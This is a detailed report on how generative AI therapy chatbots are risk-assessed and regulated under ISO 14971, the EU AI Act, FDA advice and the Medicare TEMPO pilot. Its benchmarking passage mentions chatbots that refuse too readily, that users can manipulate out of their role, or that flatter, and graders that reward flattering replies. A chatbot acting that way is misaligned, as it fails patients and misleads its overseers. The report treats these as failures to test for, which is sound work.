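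The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* proposes judging a model by multiplying the likelihood of each type of error by its severity. According to *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, one step on a risk matrix typically corresponds to a factor of ten. The high threshold does the least total harm if the maker rates a missed case one step worse than a false alarm (ten times as bad), while the low threshold does the least if the gap is two steps (a hundred times as bad). The low threshold becomes better than the middle one when a missed case is more than 70 times as bad as a false alarm.

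Most people would consider missing a suicidal patient more than 70 times worse than sending an unneeded crisis message, which is a strong argument for the low threshold. But this calculation ignores staff time and assumes that reviewers stay equally careful when seven out of eight alerts are false.

Controls can also create new risks, which the maker has to assess. A patient who mentions a dead relative and gets a helpline number may learn to avoid the subject. Hopkin and colleagues raise the broader concern that people who have a bad experience with a digital tool may be less willing to seek other help later.

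### Judging what remains and learning from use

With the middle threshold, the detector misses one real case in ten. If every patient it flags gets effective help in time, the probability of harm falls from one in 5,000 conversations to one in 50,000, which moves the hazard down one step on the matrix. The service with a million conversations a month would still have 20 preventable attempts each month.

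If the remaining risk is more than the plan allows and the maker can't practicably reduce it further, the maker must formally assess whether the medical benefits outweigh it. Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019* explains that the 2019 edition made this step more explicit. The chatbot's maker would need evidence that the chatbot relieves depression in people who would otherwise go without treatment. The maker also judges all the remaining risks together, because ten risks that are each just acceptable may together make the product unacceptable.

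Before release, the maker checks that it has carried out the plan. After release, it has to collect, review and act on information, according to SAI Global's *Understanding the Medical Device Risk Management Standard ISO 14971:2019*. If clinics started sending the chatbot sicker patients and suicidal intent appeared in 4% of conversations, the same detector would miss 40 people per 10,000 instead of 20, although the software hadn't changed. The maker would have to revise its estimate and perhaps its threshold.

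In England, a health service that adopts the product must also assess its risks. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* lists one standard for developers, DCB0129, and another for adopters, DCB0160. A clinic might know of risks that the developer doesn't, such as that nobody there reads alerts at weekends.

### What the AI companions add

AAMI 34971 explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning (software that learns patterns from data). BSI and the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published it jointly in 2023. The guide does not change the ISO 14971 process, according to BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023). It shows how familiar hazards can affect machine learning products, describes some new ones and suggests ways to reduce them. Barbella (2023) reports that the FDA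 had already recognised the 2022 AAMI report on which the guide is based.

In June 2026 ISO published its own companion, ISO/TS 24971-2. It builds on AAMI 34971 and likewise introduces no new process, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2* lists bias, training and test data, model drift, retraining and autonomy among its topics. Drift means a model's accuracy changes over time, for instance because users start to write differently. Bias could cause the crisis detector to miss the way a retired farmer talks about suicide if its developers trained it on young people's social media posts.

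The final draft, ISO (2025), advised makers to set acceptance criteria when they first develop the concept, and to test the model on data they did not use to train it. Its introduction listed generative AI among existing AI technologies, but the published version, ISO (2026), does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. The newest international guidance on AI risk therefore does not cover most new therapy chatbots. Their makers can still use its advice for a conventional component such as the crisis detector, but none of it was written for the part that talks to patients.

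### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its own risk management rule for high-risk AI, which will apply to medical devices from August 2028. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, its steps largely match those of ISO 14971:

| ISO 14971 | Article 9 |
|---|---|
| Write a plan and keep a file | Establish, document and maintain a risk management system |
| Identify hazards | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks |
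| Estimate and evaluate risks | The same, including under foreseeable misuse |
| Control risks through design, then protection, then information | The same order, with training for deployers where appropriate |
| Judge each residual risk and the total | The same |
| Weigh residual risk against benefit | No counterpart |
| Learn from use | Evaluate further risks using data gathered after release |

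Article 9 requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable but does not mention benefits. A provider could reasonably argue that the product's benefits make a risk acceptable, and device law requires weighing risks against benefits anyway.

Article 9's main addition to ISO 14971 is fundamental rights. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so it does not directly cover an invasion of privacy that causes none of these. Under Article 9, the provider of the depression chatbot would also have to consider the 490 people whose private conversations a stranger reads because of a false alarm. A lower threshold protects more lives but exposes more people to this intrusion. If the detector works worse for people writing in a second language, that could be discrimination as well as a safety problem.

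Brennan (2019) reports in *Newly Revised ISO Standard Will Help Device Manufacturers Address Risk Management* that the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 introduced a definition of foreseeable misuse, so the concept is not entirely new. Article 9 is slightly inconsistent about misuse. One paragraph requires providers to evaluate the risks of misuse but ties control measures to risks that arise in intended use. A later paragraph calls for reducing all the risks that the provider has evaluated, so it would be unwise to rely on the narrower wording.

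Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The text refers to the system's intended purpose, but on a sensible reading the duty also applies to a chatbot for adults if teenagers are likely to use it. Providers only have to "give consideration" to whether such harm is likely.

Testing has to use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider set beforehand. For example, the provider might require the detector to catch at least 90% of suicidal statements. If it catches 180 out of 200 in a test, it scores exactly 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 85% to 93%. The provider would need a larger test or a better result to show that the detector meets the threshold.

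A company can keep a single risk file. Article 9 lets providers combine its requirements with the risk procedures they already follow under other EU laws. MDCG (2025), a set of non-binding answers from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and Artificial Intelligence Board, strongly encourages manufacturers to integrate the two sets of documents. The maker could keep one entry for the missed-intent hazard, with the usual severity, probability and controls, and add the rights at stake, the vulnerable groups and the test thresholds.

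The combined file must still satisfy both laws in full until the Commission switches off particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. The political agreement of May 2026 provides for this, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

### The British standard on clinical studies

Risk files need evidence about harms and benefits, and trials of mental health apps often supply too little of it. To improve these trials, the MHRA has sponsored PAS 709, a BSI code of practice for clinical studies. It is not a substitute for ISO 14971. BSI held a public consultation on PAS 709 in June 2026, and the MHRA expects publication in early 2027.

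PAS 709 gives recommendations on a trial's control group, sample, length of follow-up, and measures of safety, effectiveness and engagement. These choices all affect what the trial can contribute to a risk file. For example, a study of the depression chatbot that excludes anyone with suicidal thoughts would provide little evidence of how the chatbot responds to people who have them. The length of follow-up matters because someone may stop using the chatbot and come to harm a month later.

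BSI's standard *PAS 709:2026 Digital healthcare* (2026) covers studies before sale and the collection of real-world data soon after launch. It leaves out early feasibility studies and health economics. BSI wrote it for software that qualifies as a medical device but notes that it might also be useful for other products, including AI. A wellness company could therefore use it voluntarily.

### Does the process fit generative AI?

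ISO 14971 works best for a stable product with known ways of failing, such as an infusion pump. Its maker can run a thousand pumps for a month and count the leaks. A generative chatbot isn't a fixed product that can be tested this way, because it may answer the same message differently each time.

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that this undermines the process from the start. In their main example, a family doctor uses a language model to decide whether a patient needs referral for suspected lung cancer. Another doctor then uses the same model to rule out a lung abscess, which its maker never assessed it for. The same problem arises when a patient asks a depression chatbot whether to stop taking antidepressants.

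Their second objection is that when a model invents a symptom, the maker may have no sound way to estimate how often this will happen or lead to harm, so it can judge the risk only by severity. If the maker assumes the worst case, the product looks unusable, but if it rates invented answers as minor, it may underestimate a real danger.

*A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* rates the severity of the consequences of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, but not their likelihood. This is a reasonable way to compare bad answers, but it can't show whether a control works, because a missed suicidal statement gets the same top rating whether the detector misses 6 people or 50.

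*Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* goes further, stating that nobody can assess a foundation model for error rate or drift because its training data are unknown. This seems too strong, since a maker can measure how often a model fails on new conversations without knowing how another company trained it. But the result holds only for that version and that kind of conversation, and the maker may not be able to tell whether the model saw similar cases in training.

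One method is scenario testing. The maker writes conversations that contain open threats, slang and indirect hints, runs each one many times, and repeats the whole set after every update. These tests give a usable failure rate for known dangers, but they will not reveal dangers that nobody thought to script. The FDA is considering similar tests for generative AI devices.

Another response is to limit what the product does. Onitiu and colleagues want makers to start with what the model can do, then narrow its use to the questions and situations in which they can show it is safe. Makers would document which risks their controls reduce, which risks remain, and for which tasks the remaining risks are tolerable. This is harder in therapy than in lung medicine because patients decide what to talk about. The chatbot can decline to discuss medication, but it can't stop a patient from mentioning suicide.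 Fixed replies would make the chatbot predictable again at the most dangerous moments, if the detector recognises those moments.

Monitoring is the remaining safeguard. Onitiu and colleagues favour checking performance in real time, possibly with a separate program that checks the model's answers. The maker also has to choose carefully what to count. Suppose an update changes how patients phrase things, and the detector's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%. The detector then misses 40 suicidal patients per 10,000 conversations instead of 20, but the number of alerts falls only from 670 to 650, so staff who watch the alert count would probably not notice the change.

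To find the missed cases, someone would have to read conversations the detector did not flag. A random sample of 500 would contain about one missed case before the update and two after it, too few to tell whether the miss rate had changed. The maker would do better to feed scripted suicidal statements into a test copy of the live system each week and count how many the detector flags.

Even then, the chatbot's maker may not know why the result changed. Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs more documentation from the companies that build the underlying general-purpose models, and ISO 14971 does not require those companies to provide it.

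## What does the FDA want to know before a generative AI therapy is sold?

In the United States, the maker of a generative AI therapy would have to convince the FDA that the product is safe and effective before selling it. No such product has passed this review yet, so the agency has never had to say in a decision how much evidence is enough. The clearest sources on its thinking are a meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on 6 November 2025, and a discussion paper of August 2026. The committee examined one hypothetical therapy chatbot in detail, while the paper covers generative AI devices in all of medicine.

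### The authorisation record

At the November meeting Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. None used generative AI for a mental health condition. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page run by an app company, reports that the FDA's list had 1,614 devices on 29 September 2026, and still none of that kind. The GAO said the same of mental health chatbots in November.

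The FDA has authorised some products that contain a large language model, including UpDoc, which is not a mental health product. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), UpDoc converses freely but follows a fixed underlying protocol, and a clinician supervises it. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. A therapy chatbot could copy this design by using clinician-written rules to select each exercise. That would make it easier to test, but much of the risk would remain because conversation is a large part of therapy.

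FDA rules already cover therapy software without AI that patients use alongside their usual care. Pamela Scott of the FDA told the committee that makers of such software must validate it, analyse its hazards, label it properly and run well-controlled clinical trials. A stand-alone chatbot would probably need either premarket approval, the strictest route, or the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no close predecessor. Diana Zuckerman, the health research advocate, argued that the FDA should not use 510(k) for these products and should require randomised trials under the other two routes.

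### The prescription chatbot

The FDA asked the committee to start with the first section's depression chatbot, which clinicians would prescribe to adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

Members thought that patients could start therapy sooner, especially in rural areas, and that the chatbot could track their symptoms and identify those who need more care. But members worried that it might miss or misread signs of harm, invent facts or give unsafe advice. It might also overlook cues that a human therapist would use. For example, a program that only reads text can't hear that someone is speaking unusually slowly. Members were also concerned about privacy, overuse and the maker's commercial incentives.

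The committee wanted a clinician to examine the patient before the first conversation for other causes of the symptoms, such as substance use or a metabolic condition. Someone whose low mood comes from an underactive thyroid needs hormone treatment, and a chatbot that offered only therapy could delay it. Besides the crisis plan and the one-tap button for help, members suggested automatic reminders of what the chatbot is for and how long to use it. Tom Maddox, a committee member, doubted that reminders alone could overcome automation bias and thought regulators might have to limit what such systems may do.

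The FDA's minutes list the evidence that members wanted before sale:

- a stronger comparison than a waiting list;
- participants who resemble real patients, with as few exclusions as possible;
- outcomes beyond the PHQ-9 score, such as how well people function in daily life;
- the rate at which the chatbot misses safety events;
- testing in steps, starting with a clinician overseeing the chatbot.

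The choice of comparison group can decide whether a product appears to work. Patients in the Motivista trial improved even with a dummy app. If the trial had compared the real app with a waiting list instead, much of that improvement might have been mistaken for an effect of the app. John Torous, another committee member, raised this problem with Caroline Pearson because many of the studies her institute uses to evaluate digital health products had waiting lists or inactive controls. She agreed the concern was valid.

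The committee wanted the label to state that the user is talking to an AI, what the product treats, what its limits are and who may prescribe it. It also wanted crisis contacts, a warning against overuse, and an explanation of how the company tested the product and uses personal data. Several members wanted information about the foundation model too. That could help prescribers judge whether an update has made the trial results out of date, but only if the label names the version.

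Speakers disagreed about how strong the existing evidence is. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can treat mental illness. Nicholas Jacobson pointed to the good results of his team's Therabot trial. That trial is a reason to run more, but it tested only one closely monitored chatbot, so it provides little evidence about what other companies' chatbots would do.

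### Selling it without a prescription

The FDA then asked about three broader versions of the product, each with less clinician involvement. The committee considered all three much riskier than the prescription version.

The first would allow the chatbot to be sold over the counter to people already diagnosed with major depression. Members would consider this only for mild cases. They wanted evidence as strong as for supervised use, long-term safety data, a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis, and identity checks to stop others from using it. These checks would replace part of what a prescriber does, because a shop or app store can't easily tell whether a buyer has been diagnosed or is buying the chatbot for someone else.

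In the second version, the chatbot would also diagnose depression in people who had never seen a clinician about it. The committee judged this substantially riskier. Diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, assessing severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and members believed that current AI could not do these things reliably. They wanted extensive randomised trials, validated ways to rule out other conditions, and evidence that the chatbot's diagnoses closely matched clinicians' diagnoses. The chatbot would also have to stop, or hand the user over to a person, when it was uncertain or the danger was high.

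The third version would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness, and committee members rated it the most dangerous. Someone in the depressed phase of bipolar disorder can closely resemble someone with major depression but needs different treatment. A chatbot that covers both can fail in more ways, and one wrong diagnosis could misdirect weeks of therapy. The committee wanted several layers of assessment, validated biological or behavioural markers and years of further research.

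Members also suggested that trials should show that an autonomous chatbot performs as well as one with human involvement. But Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the meeting that trials of therapy chatbots need human oversight for safety. If staff step in whenever a participant is in danger, the trial can't show what would have happened without them. The maker could record what the chatbot did before each intervention, but it would still have to estimate the harm that staff prevented.

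Jacobson warned against rules that allow only prescription products or tie each product to a single diagnosis. Many patients have several disorders, and millions of people already turn to general-purpose chatbots that nobody has tested as therapy. If the FDA makes the requirements for over-the-counter products too strict, some people will probably use those chatbots instead. The committee worried that poorer patients might get a chatbot while others still saw a therapist. How much weight each argument deserves depends on whether a cheap chatbot mostly reaches people who would otherwise get no treatment, or mostly gives insurers and clinics a reason to employ fewer therapists.

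### Patients aged 21 and under

The committee asked for more evidence for children and adolescents, whom FDA device rules define as anyone up to 21, even when the therapy is prescribed. Members wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists. They also wanted a design for each age group, since a chatbot might have to change its approach as a patient grows up. Their other requests were limits on screen time, special training for prescribers, continuous clinician oversight and data sent back to the prescriber.

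Privacy is harder to settle for minors. Committee members noted that a chatbot could help a teenager whose parents resist treatment, but they also wanted families and caregivers to be educated about the product. A teenager may stop confiding in a chatbot that tells parents about every worrying message, but parents who are never told may not find out about a danger at home. The committee asked for privacy protections suited to each stage of development but did not say when a chatbot should tell parents.

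Members were very uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous version for young people. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said that children and adolescents should not use autonomous AI therapy until it had proved safe and effective in adults.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, discusses the committee's concern with autonomy more generally. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to its web page, it does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out its ideas.

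The first axis is what a software function does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four possibilities. A function may give information without directing anyone, such as a score for future heart risk. It may give information that directs action, such as a strongly worded message to seek emergency care. It may also act under a professional's supervision, or act entirely by itself.

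The second axis is how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics reports that the FDA puts advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain near the top, though both are only information.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can direct action without using words like "should" and "recommend". The FDA also wants to assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into instructions.

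The published examples come from general medicine. The following placements of three mental health tools are therefore illustrative:

| Tool | What it does | Consequences of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| An intake assistant that interviews patients and gives a psychiatrist the probability of depression | Gives information without directing | Moderate, because the psychiatrist also sees the patient and may notice the error |
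| A crisis function that decides whether to tell a user to seek emergency care | Gives information that directs action | Severe, because a suicidal user may get no help |
| An over-the-counter chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression | Acts by itself | Severe, because no professional checks the diagnosis or the treatment |

The intake assistant might be placed higher on the second axis if it analyzed the sound of a patient's voice. The FDA is considering higher placement for measurements and signal processing because users often can't check the results. For the crisis function, the agency would count both missed crises and unnecessary hospital referrals as errors. Sending too many people to hospital can cause anxiety, waste resources and lead users to ignore the message.

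The committee's prescription chatbot is harder to place than any of these. It produces only text and does not diagnose anyone or prescribe drugs, which suggests the second position. But in talk therapy the conversation is the treatment, and nobody supervises the sessions, which suggests the fourth. Crowell & Moring's examples of action are assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders, none of which resembles talk therapy. The FDA would have to settle where the chatbot belongs before a maker could use the axes to plan its evidence.

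Covington points out larger gaps. The paper doesn't specify which generative AI functions are medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three US device classes, from class I (low risk) to class III (high risk). The maker of the over-the-counter chatbot can see from the grid that its product belongs in the riskiest corner, but not whether it needs premarket approval.

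*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. Lenz reasons that errors are more likely to cause harm as software becomes more autonomous, because fewer people are there to catch them. The comparison is useful, but autonomy is only a rough substitute for probability. An autonomous program that fails once in a million conversations may cause less harm than a supervised one that fails once in a hundred, particularly if the supervisors are tired. A maker would still have to estimate the probability of harm.

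### Testing a chatbot like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering a two-stage "competency" assessment for generative AI, based on how doctors are trained. Examiners can't test a medical student on every future patient, so students sit exams and then practise under supervision. Generative AI raises the same difficulty, so the assessment would start with benchmark tests, followed by clinical confirmation. The maker would test the finished product as patients will use it, because testing the foundation model alone would miss the effect of everything built around it.

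Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements, from which each maker would choose according to its product's purpose and risk. They fall into four groups:

- **Safety.** The tests would measure how soon a chatbot escalates a worsening situation and whether it reassures people too readily. They would also check whether users can manipulate it emotionally into leaving its role. Refusing too much counts as a failure as well, so a chatbot that ended the session at every mention of sadness would not pass.
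- **Clinical proficiency.** This covers medical knowledge, asking useful follow-up questions, calculation and communication, including empathy and coercive language.
- **Generalisability.** The maker would repeat and rephrase the same questions, run long conversations and compare results across dialects, literacy levels and demographic groups.
- **Agentic competence.** This applies to systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, such as booking an urgent appointment and sending the patient's records ahead.

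Makers would set the scoring method and pass marks in advance. Graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. A language model could grade the answers if it met the same standard of independence. Using one would make large tests affordable, but in therapy especially, it may approve flattering replies that a psychologist would reject if it shares the chatbot's tendency to agree with people. Innolitics says makers should check such a grader against human judgements on part of the sample.

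The questions in a published benchmark may have been in the model's training data, so a high score might reflect memorization. Private tests avoid this problem but make products harder to compare.

The paper lists five forms of clinical confirmation in increasing order of rigour. The maker can run the product on past patient inputs, run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden (shadow deployment), have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or conduct a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial. The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study.

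The less rigorous forms of testing can't show whether a therapy chatbot makes patients better. In shadow deployment, patients never see the chatbot's replies, so the replies can't help or harm them. Tests with actors can show how the chatbot responds to a threat of suicide, but not whether it relieves depression, because the actors aren't depressed. A maker that claims its chatbot treats depression would therefore almost certainly need a prospective trial, as the committee wanted.

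A trial can't replace the benchmarks either, so the maker needs both. Suppose 20 of 300 trial participants tell the chatbot that they intend to kill themselves, and it recognises all 20. At the 95 per cent confidence level, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. If it instead recognised all of 1,000 scripted statements, the upper limit would be about 0.3 per cent, but only for statements like those in the script.

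Lenz is less impressed by the new vocabulary, because she considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially verification and validation, which device makers already perform. Her more serious criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how makers should derive pass marks for software whose answers vary. The maker of an infusion pump can specify how close the dose must be to the setting, but it is much less clear how to set a standard for how firmly a chatbot should challenge a patient who believes that everyone hates her. Experts could write a scoring guide, but therapists from different schools would probably disagree about its contents.

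The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Abrams had opposed this at the November meeting, arguing that the agency too often approves products first and looks into problems later.

### Comments from industry, clinicians and patients

More than 500 comments reached the FDA, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

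Industry groups mostly liked the two axes but wanted them to be more precise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers might place similar products differently. It also feared that if the grid had sharp boundaries, where a small change in a product's description brought a much heavier burden, companies would design around them and pay less attention to the actual risk. The fear is reasonable, since companies already choose their words carefully to keep their products classified as wellness products.

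The Chamber also opposed treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. It argued that the risk depends on whether there are adequate safeguards between the tool's output and a clinical decision. A tool that collects points for a patient to raise at the next appointment differs greatly from one that tells the patient to change a dose today. Applied Clinical Trials reported the opposing argument, that patients have less expertise to recognise errors. The Chamber's distinction makes sense for tools that prepare someone for an appointment, but it is of little use for a stand-alone therapy chatbot, because there may be no professional to catch the error.

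The Chamber also disliked the word "competency", which it thought implied human-like ability, and preferred tests of specific tasks. The difference may be small in practice, because one of the Chamber's own examples of a task, recognising when to escalate, is also the first of the FDA's benchmark elements.

ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth providers, also supported the axes but focused on the comparison. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group wants the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it. In rural or poor areas, that may be a wait of several months or no care at all. This comparison is a fair way to decide whether a product's risks are worth taking, but a poor way to test whether the product works, because almost anything that gives people attention may do better than a waiting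 list. The FDA could use this comparison to weigh benefits against risks and still require a trial with a stronger control group.

Clinicians' groups mainly want makers to be accountable for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

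The advisory committee had left the question of responsibility open. Jacobson told members that developers should be primarily accountable when a tool directly causes harm, though misuse by others complicates this. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, said that the organisations that deploy a tool usually bear the liability at present, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system for doctors. Abrams added that a company might use FDA authorisation to defend itself against patients who sue. The clinicians have an obvious interest in their proposal, but it fits the prescription chatbot well. A prescriber can check that the patient is suitable, but can't inspect the model or read every conversation. The prescriber would still reasonably be responsible for a bad prescribing decision.

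*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients also sent comments, though patient groups had explained their reasons most clearly in earlier consultations. At the November 2025 meeting, Sneha Dave of Generation Patient asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because teenagers and young adults with chronic illnesses use them for mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, answered an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices. In comments quoted by MedTech Dive, she called approval "the starting line" and said patients experience a device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests and distress. Few of these harms would appear in a count of serious adverse events, which is a good reason to ask trial participants about them directly.

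### Guidance that makers are still waiting for

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lifecycle and on what to include in an application. It was still a draft when the committee met that November. Covington, Hall Render and Crowell & Moring mentioned no final version when they analyzed the discussion paper in August and September 2026, which suggests that the guidance is still a draft.

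The FDA has also planned guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatment devices. This guidance would matter more to a therapy company because it could specify which control groups and outcomes the agency accepts. According to Moen, it had not appeared by late September 2026. He found no guidance since the committee meeting and no 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that mentioned "digital mental health". His page omits the August discussion paper, so it is not a complete record of the FDA's activity, but that paper does not provide the missing guidance.

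Covington expects formal policy on generative AI could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years later. In the meantime, it made policy case by case. In 2020, for example, it began accepting plans that let makers update their AI in ways agreed beforehand, several years before Congress expressly authorised such plans. Its standard of evidence for generative AI therapy may likewise first become clear when it decides on a particular product.

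## Can clinician supervision stand in for authorisation before sale?

The FDA has not authorised any generative AI therapy, but since 27 August 2026 some Medicare patients have been able to get one by telephone. The agency allows this under a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). Selected companies may supply unauthorised devices to patients under a clinician's supervision, and in return they send the FDA data on the results.

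Supervision can partly replace the proof of safety that authorisation normally requires, because a clinician may catch a mistake before it hurts anyone. Supervision can't show that a treatment works, so TEMPO leaves that question until patients are already using the device.

### How TEMPO and ACCESS work

TEMPO applies only within ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a ten-year Medicare payment experiment that began on 5 July 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains the terms in its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. Organisations that join receive regular payments for managing a patient's chronic condition, but get the full amount only if enough patients improve. Each organisation must appoint a physician as clinical director. ACCESS covers four clinical areas, one of which is depression and anxiety.

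These organisations normally have to use devices that the FDA has authorised for the purpose. TEMPO lets a maker ask for enforcement discretion instead. It covers only care under ACCESS, so a maker that sold the same product to a private insurer would still need authorisation. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page describes what the agency looks for:

- The maker is based in the United States and has a finished product.
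- The device presents no potential for serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare.
- Patients use it alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises.
- The maker has a plan for reducing risks and for collecting and reporting data from real use.
- The maker proposes performance goals and a statistical analysis plan for patient outcomes.
- The maker sends interim reports, for instance every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress.
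- The maker eventually applies for authorisation, using data from the pilot.

The FDA will select only devices that meet the conditions on risk and supervision. It is less strict about the plan, goals and reporting schedule, which it describes as information that "may be helpful", and about the date of the later application, which it discusses with each maker. It expects to choose up to about ten makers in each clinical area.

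A maker needs much weaker evidence to join the pilot than to get authorisation. The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the notice that launched the pilot, says a maker should have data showing that the device is adequately safe and supporting a reasonable expectation that it "could provide patient benefit". It also says that selection does not indicate how the FDA will decide on a later application.

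The condition about serious risk is hard for any depression treatment to meet, because depression can end in suicide. Both behavioural health companies in the pilot address this by excluding suicidal people, so their devices meet the condition only if screening works and someone notices when a patient later becomes suicidal.

### Which rules the FDA has waived

Makers could ask the FDA not to enforce the rules on authorisation before sale, investigational devices, informed consent, and ethics boards, which check a study's plan before it recruits anyone. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, from July 2026, says the waiver covers "certain requirements, such as premarket authorization and investigational device requirements". The page doesn't mention consent or ethics boards, but "such as" means the list may be incomplete. The FDA's terms with each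 company do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether either behavioural health company has a waiver from the consent and ethics board rules.

CMS separately requires organisations that use a TEMPO device to obtain "enhanced consent", which means telling patients that the device is in an FDA pilot and that certain data will go to the FDA. CMS does not mention telling them that the FDA has not yet evaluated whether the device works, which many patients would probably consider more important. The consent rule also does not replace an ethics board, which can reject a bad plan before any patient has to judge it.

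Recruitment makes consent more important. In *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, Limbic offers to find suitable patients in the claims data of accountable care organisations, which are groups of providers that share in any savings they make for Medicare. It would enrol these patients in their physician's name, with the physician's sign-off and a period in which patients can opt out. A patient who overlooks a letter hasn't consented, so Limbic would still need to obtain enhanced consent separately.

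The waiver also benefits companies financially. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that many studies of digital health products don't need FDA approval anyway, because only studies of significant-risk devices do. For a study that does fall under the investigational device rules, the firm considers being able to sell the device and charge for it one of TEMPO's main benefits.

### Limbic's Unpacked

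Unpacked delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. An AI voice agent conducts scheduled 20-minute sessions by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a landline is enough, so patients don't need a smartphone or an internet connection.

The service is for English-speaking ACCESS patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device ...* (2026) says it excludes patients with suicidal ideation, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and those over 80 with signs of frailty. Innolitics thinks these exclusions limit the consequences of a wrong output, and would place Unpacked among products that act under a professional's supervision.

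Limbic says that licensed clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, and can adjust the treatment or take it over. The AI conducts sessions between the patient's contacts with a clinician, and clinicians mostly review them afterwards. Clinicians also receive safety alerts in real time, but only if the software raises them, so a session may take place with nobody listening.

If the software detects a risk in what a patient says, it sends the patient to a person instead of passing the message to the language model. When a patient is at immediate risk, the clinician escalates through what Limbic calls established clinical protocols. The company's announcement gives no response time. Patients can check in with the service at any hour, so it matters a good deal whether a clinician is on duty overnight.

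The risk detector's published results are modest. Innolitics reports an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,626 messages. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of risky messages that the detector catches with the share of its alerts that are genuine. A detector could score 0.69 by catching 90% of risky messages with 44% of its alerts false, or by catching only 55% with 7% false. The score alone therefore doesn't give the miss rate, which the FDA's advisory committee had wanted to see. A suicidal patient may well say several worrying things in one call, which gives the detector more than one chance to catch the risk, and Limbic may have improved the detector since.

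The main evidence for the therapy itself is a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Its 227 participants had problems such as low mood, worry or low self-confidence and did not report being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one live session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's software, which screens what the patient says, directs the model's next step and checks its draft reply. Twenty-two CBT-trained clinicians then rated anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the session.

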